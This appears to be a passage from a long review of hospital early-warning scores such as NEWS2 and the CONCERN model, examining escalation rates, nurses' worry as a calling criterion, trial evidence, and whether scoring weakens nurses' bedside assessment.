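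Nurses in Oxford also doubted the score itself. They pointed to patients who worried them but whose scores did not trigger a call, including two with bleeding from the oesophagus whom they considered the sickest on the ward. Danish nurses in *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* found scoring useful but were frustrated by its lack of flexibility. But nurses worried about making mistakes when hospitals let them modify the score. Some may want a more flexible rule but not sole responsibility for departing from it.

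#### How much each cause matters

In the Melbourne interviews, which covered one health service, about 27% of staff expected a negative or hostile reaction from medical colleagues if they called the emergency team, and 13% expected one from nursing colleagues. Only one person in 83 felt too junior to call. Belief that the patient was under control was much more common than any of these concerns. These figures are rough, and staff may have played down their fears because the researchers worked for the same organisation.

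Reminding staff of the rules is unlikely to be enough, because most of those interviewed in Melbourne already knew that the patient had triggered. The Victorian audits came from a trial in which trained facilitators worked with nurses on 18 wards for six months to remove obstacles to taking observations and calling for help. Another 18 wards received only the usual policies and information. Nurses on the wards with facilitators were not significantly more likely to escalate as required, either at six months or at a year.

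### Responses to the Epic and Rothman indices

Much less is known about how clinicians respond to these two indices. Few published studies report how often clinicians open, acknowledge or act on the scores, so it is unclear whether nurses and doctors treat them differently.

At Yale New Haven Hospital, Rothman Index alerts went to the phones of nurses trained in critical care. According to *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses*, these nurses, who described themselves as "a second pair of eyes", reviewed the patient's record, went to the bedside if necessary and worked with the ward nurse. In this system, a ward nurse who is busy or doubtful cannot stop the alert, but the responding nurse can still override it after reading the record, without seeing the patient.

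The chart reviews by Byrd and colleagues and by Winter and colleagues suggested that staff often already know what the two indices show. The nurses in the American focus groups felt the same about their own alerts, though people tend to remember having known something all along.

Hospitals could settle much of this from their own logs. The software can record when an alert appeared and when somebody opened it, and the patient's record shows when staff next took observations or ordered treatment. An opened alert is weak evidence that somebody considered the patient, since a nurse may click on it only to clear the screen. A new set of observations ten minutes later is much better evidence.

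### Telling judgement from inattention in hospital data

An auditor who finds a trigger without a call can start by looking for a recorded reason. A note written at the time is convincing if it mentions something specific about the patient, such as "seen at 3 p.m., pain controlled, recheck in an hour". A hospital could require staff to enter a reason in the software, but they would soon learn to pick the quickest menu option. A missing reason does not prove inattention. In Melbourne, four people said that staff had agreed different limits for the patient but never written them down.

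The auditor can then check whether anyone attended to the patient. In Victoria, nurses had recorded at least one action, such as adjusting oxygen or repeating the vital signs, in 64% of the audits with an emergency-level trigger and 30% of those with a lower-level trigger. Inattention is most likely in the cases with no recorded action, though some of those patients may have had care that nobody recorded.

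How often staff called also varied with the type of trigger. At the lower level in Victoria, staff made the required call in 68% of audits with a high temperature, but in only 7% of those with a low temperature and 7% of those with reduced consciousness. Staff may have suspected a poor reading when the temperature was low. It is harder to see a good general reason for not calling about reduced consciousness, although some of these patients may only have been sleepy.

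#### Whether calls jump at the trigger

If staff followed the rule mechanically, the call rate would leap from almost nothing just below the trigger to almost 100% at it. If they relied only on judgement, it would climb steadily as patients got sicker. If they paid no attention to the patient's condition or the score, it would stay flat. The Nottingham results show how often each NEWS2 total led to a call:

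| NEWS2 total | No vital sign scoring 3 | At least one vital sign scoring 3 | All observations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 5.7% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

Staff called far too rarely to have been following the rule mechanically, but the call rate rose too much with the score for them to have been ignoring their patients. The rate does seem to jump at a total of 5. Among patients with no vital sign scoring 3, it more than tripled between totals of 4 and 5. Among those with a vital sign scoring 3, it rose by less than half. This is what one would expect if the threshold itself influenced staff, because a single 3 already requires an urgent review, so reaching a total of 5 changes less.

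The size of the effect is uncertain. In the first group, the rate grew by a factor of about 1.75 between totals of 3 and 4. If it had grown by the same factor again, it would have reached 1.2% at a total of 5 instead of 2.3%. On that rough assumption, the threshold accounted for nearly half of this group's calls at a total of 5. The jump may also have come from the nurses who filter alerts for the whole hospital rather than from ward staff.

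#### Whether the patients not called for did better

If staff use good judgement about when to call, patients who do not get a call should do better than patients with similar scores who do. In Nottingham, 24% of patients with at least one call died in hospital, compared with 7% of those with none. After adjustment for each patient's average score, those with a call still had four times the odds of dying. Missing triggers at random would not have produced this difference, so staff were probably using information that the score lacks to identify the sicker patients.

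The comparison is imperfect because an average score can hide a brief, severe deterioration, and staff have more chances to call about a patient who stays longer. Staff could also choose well overall and still misjudge individual patients. The percentages imply that about 32 patients died without any out-of-hours call. Some would have reached a ceiling of care, and office-hours staff may have seen others, but Gonem and colleagues could not rule out that an earlier call would have saved some of them. To find out, a senior clinician would have to read those patients' notes.

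## Calling because a clinician is worried

A worry criterion is meant to find some of the patients the score misses. In Birmingham, a NEWS2 trigger of 5 missed more than half of the deaths and intensive care admissions.

Hospitals differ in how much weight they give to worry. At Liverpool, worry alone was enough to call the emergency team. Under NEWS2, it adds no points but can justify escalation at any score. A Dutch score introduced in 2009 counts the nurse's level of concern as one item alongside the vital signs, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025). Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, point out that when worry is part of a score, the patient's vital signs must also get worse before the total reaches the trigger, so the nurse loses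 the chance to call early. Some hospitals also act on the worry of patients and relatives, as in England under Martha's Rule.

Worry can account for a large share of calls. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 25% of calls at one hospital came from nurses' concern rather than an objective trigger. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,634 calls at a private hospital in São Paulo. Worry was the only recorded reason for 27% of them, worry and abnormal vital signs together for 39%, and abnormal vital signs alone for 34%.

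### What nurses notice

Douw and colleagues collected 170 descriptions of worry from 18 studies and merged them into 37 signs in ten groups. The examples below are based on their list, and none of them would add a point to NEWS2 by itself.

| Group | What a nurse might notice |
|---|---|
| Breathing | The patient cannot finish a sentence, although the breathing rate is normal |
| Circulation | The skin is clammy or paler than yesterday |
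| Temperature | The patient has a shivering fit before any fever shows |
| Mental state | The patient is slower and vaguer than before, but not confused |
| Agitation | The patient cannot get comfortable and keeps pressing the call button |
| Pain | The patient has a new pain, or an old one is getting worse |
| Unexpected course | The patient is not eating or recovering as expected |
| The patient's own feeling | The patient has a sense of impending doom |
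| The nurse's impression | There is an odd look in the patient's eyes |
| Knowing without a reason | The nurse is sure that something is wrong but cannot say what |

Worry can be based on objective findings as well as hunches, since the 37 signs include fever, an irregular heartbeat and a rising breathing rate. When researchers asked nurses how they recognized deterioration, they described gut feelings and patients who did not look right. But the studies that analysed actual worry calls found nothing from the last three groups in the table. Nurses may rarely call because of a feeling alone, or they may do so and then record a reason that sounds more objective.

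Byrne and colleagues analysed 22 articles and defined worry as a nurse's sense of knowing the patient, built up by assessing, sensing, recognising and processing information. That definition would cover much of ordinary nursing, so it would not help an auditor decide which calls were prompted by worry. Its emphasis on knowing the patient is more useful. In one of their examples, a usually boisterous patient has become sombre, a change that an agency nurse on a first shift could not notice.

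There is much less research on doctors' worry. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which concern from a nurse or doctor was more common among patients who later had a cardiac arrest than among comparison patients. Doctors probably need a worry criterion less, because they can order tests or treatment themselves.

### Asking nurses to rate their worry

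Romero-Brufau and colleagues tested a five-point rating of nurses' worry on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses rated each patient at the start of a shift and again whenever their worry changed. A rating of 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, and 2 to 4 meant increasing worry. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift) and 169 events: 86 calls to the response team, 76 transfers to intensive care and seven cardiac or respiratory arrests.

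| Worry rating | Times a nurse raised a rating to this level | Response team call within 24 hours | Intensive care transfer, per patient-day | Likelihood ratio for transfer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 or more | 1,430 | 16% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 3 or more | 405 | 37% | 2.6% | 17.8 |
| 4 | 92 | 63% | 5.8% | 40.4 |

The likelihood ratio compares how often nurses gave a rating before a transfer with how often they gave it when no transfer followed. The AUROC for a transfer within 24 hours was 0.96 using all five levels and 0.92 using three, both higher than for most early-warning scores.

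Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. The study reports an ordinary transfer risk of 0.15% per patient-day, but 76 transfers in 31,159 eight-hour shifts is about 0.7% per patient-day. There were also only 86 team calls, while 16% of 1,430 would be about 229, although several ratings could have preceded the same call. The pattern of rising risk is more believable than the exact percentages.

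The outcomes also depended partly on the nurses. When a rating rose to 2 or more, the nurse contacted a doctor or another prescriber at least 93% of the time, and that contact could lead to a team call or a transfer. For a more independent check, three reviewers read the records of 492 suspected deteriorations without seeing the ratings. In 380 of them (77%), at least two reviewers agreed that the patient was deteriorating and needed a bedside assessment. The reviewers did not assess patients whose nurses were unconcerned, so the study cannot show how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

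Much of the apparent advantage of nurses' worry over NEWS2 comes from a looser definition of a correct alarm. By the reviewers' standard, only 23% of the nurses' alarms were false, compared with 98% for a NEWS2 trigger of 5 in Birmingham. But the Birmingham study counted an alarm as correct only if the patient died or entered intensive care within a day. Judged by intensive care transfer, even a worry rating of 3 or more was correct only 2.6% of the time.

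Reviewers confirmed 68% of the suspected deteriorations reported by nurses in their first year and 79% of those reported by more experienced nurses. First-year nurses were right often enough that a hospital would have little reason to exclude them from using a worry criterion. However, Mayo selects its nurses carefully, and results elsewhere might be worse.

The researchers also compared 611 ratings with those of the nurse in charge. The two agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nurses rated only about 2% of patients at 2 or more at the start of a shift, and two nurses who each picked 2% at random would agree about 96% of the time. The agreement would be more impressive if the patients in this comparison were unusually sick, but the paper does not report whether they were.

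Other scales break worry into specific signs. The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score uses nine of the ten groups in the table of signs, leaving out "knowing without a reason". The Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale gives up to 2 points for each of nine items, such as gaze and facial expression, and treats a total of 5 or more as high risk. Its developers reported that it outperformed NEWS at one hospital. Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024), in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, object that the scale does not clearly distinguish "present" from "very present" and that changes in skin colour are harder to see on dark skin. A checklist like this makes ratings easier to compare, but a nurse's worry adds no points if the reason for it is not on the list.

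### What worry adds to a score

The São Paulo calls suggest which patients a hospital would miss if it relied on vital signs alone. The response team there is an intensive care doctor who arrives within five minutes. The patient went to intensive care after 40% of the calls made only because of worry and 50% of those made only because of abnormal vital signs. These percentages imply that worry-only calls led to about 505 of roughly 1,960 transfers, or a quarter. Some of those patients would have reached a vital-sign trigger later, and a nurse may have recorded only worry when a vital sign was abnormal too. Even so, the 40% transfer rate shows that nurses who called only out of worry were often responding to a serious problem.

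Gentil and colleagues suggest that worry may have prompted earlier calls and so prevented some transfers. The lower transfer rate is weak evidence for this, because patients with normal vital signs may have been less ill. Doctors gave drugs after about three-quarters of calls in both groups, which means many patients who stayed on the ward were still treated.

*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much adding signs of nurse concern to a score improved predictions of death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. The score was the Modified Early Warning Score, and the sign of concern was the number of times nurses recorded observations, on the assumption that worried nurses check more often.

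| Information used | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early-warning score | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Frequency of observations | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

Using both kinds of information produced about three false alarms for each correct one, down from seven with the score alone. Some of that gain may have come from the new weights that the combined model estimated for the vital signs, since the score kept its fixed points. The patients were also in intensive care, where nurses check everyone far more often than on a ward.

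### How CONCERN infers worry

CONCERN, a model developed mainly at Columbia University and Mass General Brigham, infers nurses' worry from their records, so they do not have to fill in a rating. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* that a worried nurse tends to check a patient more often than the rules require and at unusual times. The model therefore counts how often and when nurses record vital signs, and largely ignores the values. A blood pressure reading at 3 a.m. can raise the predicted risk even if it is normal.

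The model also counts nurses' comments on readings, extra doses of as-needed drugs, scheduled drugs that nurses withhold, and mentions of 21 topics in nursing notes. Comments about oxygen saturation are particularly informative. Nurses often write one when they have to keep increasing a patient's oxygen to hold the saturation steady. NEWS2 can miss this kind of decline.

Every hour, the software updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. Nurses and doctors can click it to see the reasons for the color. The icon does not interrupt anyone and no rule requires a response to it, so staff still have to decide whether to call.

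Measured by likelihood ratios, a red CONCERN icon was about as informative about an event 48 hours away as a high NEWS was about an event six hours away. The developers therefore say that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. This does not mean that a typical patient's icon turns red 42 hours before NEWS reaches its trigger.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the model in four hospitals in two American health systems. They randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units to show the icon or continue usual care, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays of more than 24 hours. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025.

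| | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 35.6% lower hazard |
| Unanticipated transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 24.9% higher hazard |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower hazard |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 8.6% shorter |

The hazard is the rate at which an event happens among patients still in hospital who have not yet had it. The paper's headline figure is an 11.2% shorter length of stay, but its averages and its adjusted ratio both give 8.6%. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

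NEJM Journal Watch calculated from the raw death rates that hospitals would need to use CONCERN for 250 patients to prevent one death. The true number is probably higher, because the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine. Patients in intensive care are more likely to die, so that imbalance would raise the usual-care death rate. The researchers' result, adjusted for time in intensive care, implies about one death prevented per 300 patients.

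Cutting deaths by a third would be a remarkably large effect for an icon that nobody had to act on, and the way the trial counted deaths gives some reason to doubt it. A death counted only if it was the patient's first trial outcome. If a patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and then died, the analysis counted the transfer but not the death.

The adjusted results imply about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers in the CONCERN group than under usual care. If transferred patients in the two groups otherwise fared alike, uncounted deaths after transfer could cancel out the benefit only if nearly all the extra transferred patients died, which seems unlikely. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* also describes a follow-up study of 1,013 unanticipated transfers, in which patients from CONCERN wards were less likely to die in hospital. But if CONCERN led staff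 to transfer patients who were less severely ill, mortality after transfer would fall even if moving them sooner didn't help. A count of all deaths in each group, whether or not the patient was transferred first, would be more convincing.

The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any trial outcome. This is a problem if the icon affected those orders. For example, a red icon might prompt a doctor to talk to a dying patient, who then chooses comfort care. That patient's death would not be counted in the CONCERN group, while a similar patient on a usual-care ward might die without such an order and be counted. The researchers could check for this by comparing how many patients were excluded from each group.

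The trial had a respectable 37 units in each group but counted only 446 deaths, or about six per unit. A few intensive care units with unusually sick patients could have affected the result, particularly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the trial ran. Patients also moved between CONCERN and usual-care units, and doctors who worked on both may have become more alert on both. That would make CONCERN look less effective than it was.

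Staff knew which units had the icon. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), planned about 30 minutes of training, along with posters, pocket cards and local champions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra attention to deterioration. Knowing about the icon could also affect decisions about transfers, though not the recording of deaths.

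The rise in transfers could be how CONCERN saved lives, or it could partly be a drawback. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, praised the trial but asked whether every early rescue had been necessary. A patient who would have recovered on the ward may take an intensive care bed that a sicker patient needs.

### If nurses' record-keeping changes

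CONCERN depends on a link between nurses' worry and their record-keeping, and that link could weaken. If monitors send readings to the record automatically, a reading at 3 a.m. no longer shows that a nurse chose to check. The developers expect nurses to write more comments as they enter fewer numbers, and they plan to adapt the model. Their expectation is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

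A strict track-and-trigger system could also weaken the link between frequent checks and a nurse's worry, because the nurse may only be following the schedule that NEWS2 requires. In an English hospital, CONCERN might therefore partly repeat what NEWS2 had already shown. Its developers would need to retrain it to detect checks beyond those required.

Gleason also points out that charting habits vary between wards and nurses, and that busy staff may take vital signs on time but enter them later. A patient on an overstretched ward could have a green icon because nobody has had time to enter the latest readings. The model uses the past 12 hours of records, so it can include late entries, but they don't affect the icon until staff enter them. According to the protocol, staff might overlook patients with green icons.

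Nurses who understand the model could also change what they record. A nurse who cannot persuade a doctor to come might add comments until the icon turns yellow. Gleason sees this as a possible benefit because it gives nurses another way to show concern. But if many nurses did it for mildly worrying patients, a yellow icon would become a weaker sign of deterioration. Others might record less to avoid questions about a red icon. Hospitals could watch for both by checking whether the number of comments rises after they introduce CONCERN, and whether yellow and red icons still predict deterioration as well as before.

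### Whether worry makes a score safe to follow

Supporters of a worry criterion can argue that it makes a score safer to follow, because staff can respond to every score above the trigger without having to treat a low score as proof that the patient is well. A nurse who sees a pale, restless patient with a NEWS2 of 1 can call, and a high score still prompts a call when the nurse has noticed nothing wrong.

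A written policy that lets staff call because they are worried may do little where colleagues challenge calls made without an abnormal score or vital sign. Byrne and colleagues found that nurses who expect others to dismiss their worry may wait and watch the patient instead of calling. They cite research from Asian hospitals in which nurses noticed deterioration before the vital signs changed, but doctors relied mainly on objective data. In Melbourne, most of the staff interviewed about missed or late calls had been worried about their patients, who also met the criteria for calling the emergency team.

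A worry rating or a CONCERN icon might help by giving the nurse something to cite, but neither guarantees a response. At the Mayo Clinic, prescribers came to the bedside in only 43% of cases in which a nurse's worry rose to 4, the highest level. The researchers had not told prescribers about the rating, and prescribers who knew what a 4 meant might have come more often.

The response team can probably do more to encourage these calls. Byrne and colleagues describe a hospital that replaced the doctors leading its response team with nurse practitioners. Nurses became less afraid to speak up, and more of them called because they were concerned. A hospital can check whether its worry criterion works by measuring the share of calls that staff make on worry alone. At the two hospitals described earlier, that share was about a quarter. If it is close to zero, staff probably do not feel free to use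 the criterion.

Even a well-supported criterion cannot help a patient nobody is worried about. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* examined the messages staff sent one another before 5,114 deteriorations. In 12.6% of cases, nobody had sent a message about the patient in the previous 24 hours, and in 54%, nobody had sent a new one in the previous six hours. Staff may have spoken in person, so these figures do not show how often everyone missed the problem. But a nurse with too many patients may not spend long enough with any of them to become worried, and those patients' safety still depends on somebody taking their observations and acting on the score.

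## Whether scoring weakens nurses' own assessment

A worry criterion helps only if nurses look at their patients closely enough to become worried, and some nurses and researchers think scoring discourages this. They fear that taking observations, which is often left to an assistant, becomes a task done to produce a number, and that the nurse then reads the number without checking the patient's colour, breathing effort, behaviour or change since the day before.

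A man breathing 22 times a minute, with a pulse of 95 and otherwise normal vital signs, has a NEWS2 of 3. He may also be grey, using his neck muscles to breathe and no longer talking to his wife. The Royal College of Physicians recommends that a registered nurse assess him, but a nurse who only checks that the total is below 5 will miss all three signs.

A nurse who misses signs of deterioration when a patient's score is reassuring may be able to assess patients well but defer to the score, in which case she would do better without seeing it. Or she may have lost the skill through lack of practice, or never learned it, and would miss the signs either way. There is some evidence of deference but very little about lost skill.

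### The complaint about junior nurses

In the London interviews by Nadaf and colleagues, senior nurses complained that some junior nurses followed the protocol without asking what was wrong with the patient. One, a nurse for 41 years, said nurses were "doing ourselves out of a job" if they did not think about the cause. Another said that trainees she had taught the ABCDE assessment, which covers airway, breathing, circulation, disability (mainly consciousness) and exposure (looking over the whole body), still checked blood pressure first.

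Beginners in most skilled work rely on rules, so senior nurses might have made the same complaint before NEWS existed. Nadaf and colleagues accept that new nurses need rules. They are more worried that junior nurses tended to step back once a senior nurse or the outreach team took over, and so got little practice in working out what was wrong.

Douglas, Alexeev and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming nursing assessment in acute hospitals*, blame the wider rapid response system. They concluded from surveys, interviews and observation in Australia that calling criteria based on late signs of deterioration had led ward nurses to concentrate on patients who already needed rescuing.

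### What nurses gain from a score

Many nurses defend scoring. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* reports on six focus groups with 45 Danish nurses, who said the score gave them a shared language with doctors. A surgical nurse could say that a patient's score had risen from 3 to 8 in six hours, and the doctor would understand. The nurses also said that scoring helped inexperienced colleagues and led nurses to discuss difficult patients aloud, especially when they could adjust the score.

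A score also requires someone to visit the patient. Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues (2023), in *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, cite a study of Danish wards before NEWS was introduced, in which one patient in five developed abnormal vital signs and nurses were unaware of half of these cases. Nurses without a score were therefore not necessarily watching their patients closely.

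But a shared language based on numbers can make other observations harder to communicate. Nurses in the Danish focus groups said that doctors took their concern less seriously when the score was only 2. A London nurse had often thought a patient looked unwell, but the doctor would point out that the NEWS was zero. If doctors respond only to numbers, nurses have less reason to look for anything else. Scoring could plausibly weaken nurses' assessment in this way, but nobody appears to have tested it.

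### How Danish nurses combined the score with their own view

Langkjaer and colleagues watched 32 nurses for 180 hours on 15 wards in six hospitals in 2019. Some hospitals used NEWS and others used the Individual Early Warning Score, which lets nurses adjust the total. Nurses began a shift by copying each patient's recent scores onto paper, but one said she still had to see her patients to know how they were.

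Taking the observations often gave them that chance. While measuring a patient's blood pressure after surgery, one nurse asked how he was, learned that he had slept badly and was in pain, and offered more painkillers. But when nurses were busy, they sometimes gave the observations to students or healthcare assistants, and on some wards this was routine. A student might record the same blood pressure but not ask about pain, or not recognize that a new pain mattered.

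The nurses also adapted the rules to their patients. On a blood diseases ward they paid extra attention to fever, because infection is especially dangerous for those patients. They often took observations more frequently than the protocol required when something worried them, but sometimes put off a set to help a patient to the toilet. On a neurology ward where several patients had high scores, a nurse said staff were used to acute illness and were not nervous about deterioration. The researchers did not compare the nurses' judgements with what happened to the patients, so this attitude might reflect either skill or a habit of accepting danger.

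Being able to adjust the score seemed to make some nurses think harder. They looked at the individual vital signs as well as the total, and some raised the score to warn colleagues. One nurse lowered a score by 2 because of a patient's chronic illness, which avoided a call to the doctor that she considered pointless.

Other nurses were afraid to adjust the score. An orthopaedic nurse worried that lowering it would delay the next observations and that he would be responsible if the patient got worse in the meantime. On some wards nobody adjusted scores. An emergency nurse in the focus groups said the system depended on trust, since having to check every colleague's adjustments would be stressful.

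Some nurses in the focus groups had the same fear about ordinary NEWS. They felt they were breaking the protocol when they took observations more often than it required, although it sets only a minimum. One said that nurses documented their actions to "cover our backs". This fear could discourage nurses from using their judgement even if their skills were intact.

These studies are better at showing how nurses work than at measuring the effect of a score. The nurses had volunteered and knew a researcher was watching. Several of the researchers also worked on the trial of the adjustable score and may have been inclined to see benefits in it.

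#### Reasoning that nurses do not write down

An audit of the notes may miss assessments that nurses made but did not record. Jones, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked nurses in Perth, Western Australia, why they had not recorded a call after a patient met one of the chart's lower-level triggers (*Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*). Six had not realized that a call was required, 13 had decided against calling, and 15 had called but forgotten to record it.

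In interviews with 27 nurses, most described careful reasoning but said they rarely explained it when they called for help. One had done an ECG first because she expected the doctor to want it. Another trusted her instincts but felt she could not tell a doctor that something was "not quite right". The researchers asked specifically about critical thinking, so the nurses probably described more of it. The hospital also used single triggers rather than a total score. The researchers suggest testing a space on the chart for nurses' reasoning.

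### What coronary-care nurses said they would assess

Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken (2025), in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, gave 34 nurses in England a written case online. The patient was breathing fast and showed early signs of deterioration but had a NEWS2 of only 3. The nurses saw the vital signs and typed how they would assess the patient. If they asked for a heart tracing or said they would listen to the chest, the survey showed them the tracing or played the breath sounds.

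The researchers counted how many of 24 items each nurse mentioned, and the median was 5. Only two nurses, who had mentioned 13 and 14 items, fully identified the problem, a heart attack with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Another 11 were partly right and 21 were wrong.

Even so, 28 of the 34 chose an appropriate response, which the researchers defined in terms of monitoring and escalation. Nurses can therefore get a patient the right help without knowing what is wrong, which is much of a score's purpose. This result is less reassuring if the nurse has to decide what to do before help arrives.

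Some junior nurses relied heavily on NEWS2 in their answers, while some senior nurses questioned whether it suited coronary care. But nurses with more experience or education did not mention significantly more items. The study included only 34 people, so it could easily have missed a difference.

The low median may also understate how much these nurses do at the bedside. They may not have listed vital signs that were already on the screen, and people tend to type fewer steps than they would take with a real patient. The study had no comparison group of nurses who had never used a score, so it cannot show whether NEWS2 narrowed anyone's assessment.

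### The ENCORE trial

If nurses' own assessment has become too narrow, a hospital can try to broaden it without abandoning its triggers. Douglas and colleagues tested a programme to do this in the ENCORE trial, which analysed results from 29 general wards in five Australian hospitals. They had randomly assigned ten of these wards to the programme and 19 to usual care.

Nurses on the ENCORE wards examined every patient at the start of every shift, using their eyes, hands and a stethoscope as well as monitors. Each ward added checks for its own specialty. The registered nurse responsible for a patient also joined the discussion on ward rounds. More than 90% of permanent nursing staff attended workshops, and each ward had a nurse to lead the change two days a week for six months. The researchers then counted outcomes for the next six months:

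| Outcome | ENCORE wards, per 1,000 admissions | Usual care, per 1,000 admissions | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emergency team calls | 86.8 | 90.4 | 1.31 (0.98 to 1.77) |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 8.6 | 9.9 | 1.37 (0.73 to 2.55) |
| Resuscitations on the ward | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.65 (0.36 to 1.16) |
| Unexpected deaths | 6.2 | 8.5 | 0.94 (0.60 to 1.46) |

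A ratio above 1 means the event was more common on the ENCORE wards after adjustment. The first two ratios show the opposite of the raw rates, probably because ENCORE patients were younger, had fewer other illnesses and had shorter stays. The researchers had expected fewer team calls, but their best estimate was a 31% increase, and the result is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than 75%. They call the overall results inconclusive.

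The effect seemed to depend on how many other illnesses a patient had. Among patients with none, the rate of team calls was 40% lower on the ENCORE wards, but it was higher among those with three or more. On those wards, patients with at most one other illness also had 40% lower odds of unexpected death, while those with two or more had 2.8 times the odds of an unplanned move to intensive care. Douglas and colleagues suggest that nurses who found a problem early could deal with it themselves in simple cases but rightly called for help in complicated ones.

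That explanation is plausible, and the researchers had planned to look for such differences. But they chose a cutoff of two illnesses for the rarer outcomes because there were so few events, and ten wards is a small sample for conclusions about subgroups. The count of unexpected deaths also excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, so, as in the CONCERN trial, more such orders could have lowered the count without anyone living longer.

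Both groups of wards kept their existing triggers, so even a clear success would have shown only that training in assessment helps, not that triggers had weakened assessment. Two more Australian trials will have the same limitation. *The ACCELERATE Plus (assessment and communication excellence for safe patient outcomes) Trial* sets out a 16-part examination for the start of each shift, including effort of breathing, speech and skin. Curtis, Considine and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of another nursing framework in *Implementation evaluation of an evidence-informed hospital inpatient nursing framework (HIRAID® Inpatient)*.

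### What would show that nurses had lost skill

One good test would measure how nurses assess patients before and after a hospital introduces a score, with similar wards without the score as a comparison. Another would hide the score and ask nurses what they notice, what they think is wrong and how worried they are. To detect lost skill, this second test would have to compare nurses who had worked with scores for years with similar nurses who had not. No published study appears to have run either test for bedside assessment on general wards.

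*Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards* describes a 2010 trial on six surgical wards in Cape Town, which is the closest to a before-and-after test. Three wards received a chart with an early-warning score and training in how to use it, while the other three kept charts without a score. A later paper, *Testing effectiveness of the revised Cape Town modified early warning and SBAR*, reports that the new chart and training improved nurses' knowledge and their recording of vital signs, but not their response to patients who triggered.

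The improvement in knowledge is the opposite of what critics would predict. But the researchers measured it with a written test, and the training rather than the scoring may have caused it. The trial lasted only a few months, and skills could take years to fade. The researchers also did not test whether nurses noticed a patient's colour or behaviour.

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) comes closest to a hidden-score test. Its 462 participants each judged ten patient cases, with different kinds of AI help or none, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*. Some saw a predicted percentage risk that the patient would soon need emergency care. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* reports that accurate predictions improved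 performance by 50% to 60%, while inaccurate ones made it much worse.

That is good evidence of deference, because people shown a wrong number misjudged cases that they handled better without it. It does not show that they had lost skill. All but 12 of the participants were nursing students, and they were monitoring patients remotely, so they could not have seen that a patient looked grey.

Nurses' judgement also compares well with scores. In *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, early-warning scores were about as good as trained triage nurses at identifying patients who would soon die or need intensive care. Torvik and colleagues cite similar findings from hospital wards, and the Mayo Clinic nurses' worry ratings were accurate too. These results make a large general decline in skill unlikely, but they cannot rule out a smaller one, because nobody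 measured the same nurses' judgement before they used scores.

### Separating the score from delegation and staffing

Much of what critics blame on scoring has other causes. The London nurses told Nadaf and colleagues that they delegated observations mainly because of their workload. Fixed observation rounds were already a habit and NEWS did not change them, and nurses had complained about invented breathing rates before NEWS was introduced.

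One of the London nurses said a round of ten patients takes an hour. At that rate, observations every four hours take up three hours of a 12-hour shift. A nurse with ten patients would have good reason to delegate the observations even if no one added up a score. Abolishing the score would give the nurse more time only if the hospital also reduced the observations.

But scoring can make delegation easier. A senior London nurse thought NEWS was particularly useful for assistants because they had less training in recognizing a trend. Hospital managers who trust the total may feel safer assigning observations to staff who haven't been taught to interpret them. Scoring can also add to the workload, and Torvik and colleagues warn that time spent on patients with high scores leaves less for finding problems in patients with low scores. That would weaken the assessment of low-scoring patients even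 if nurses remained as skilled as before.

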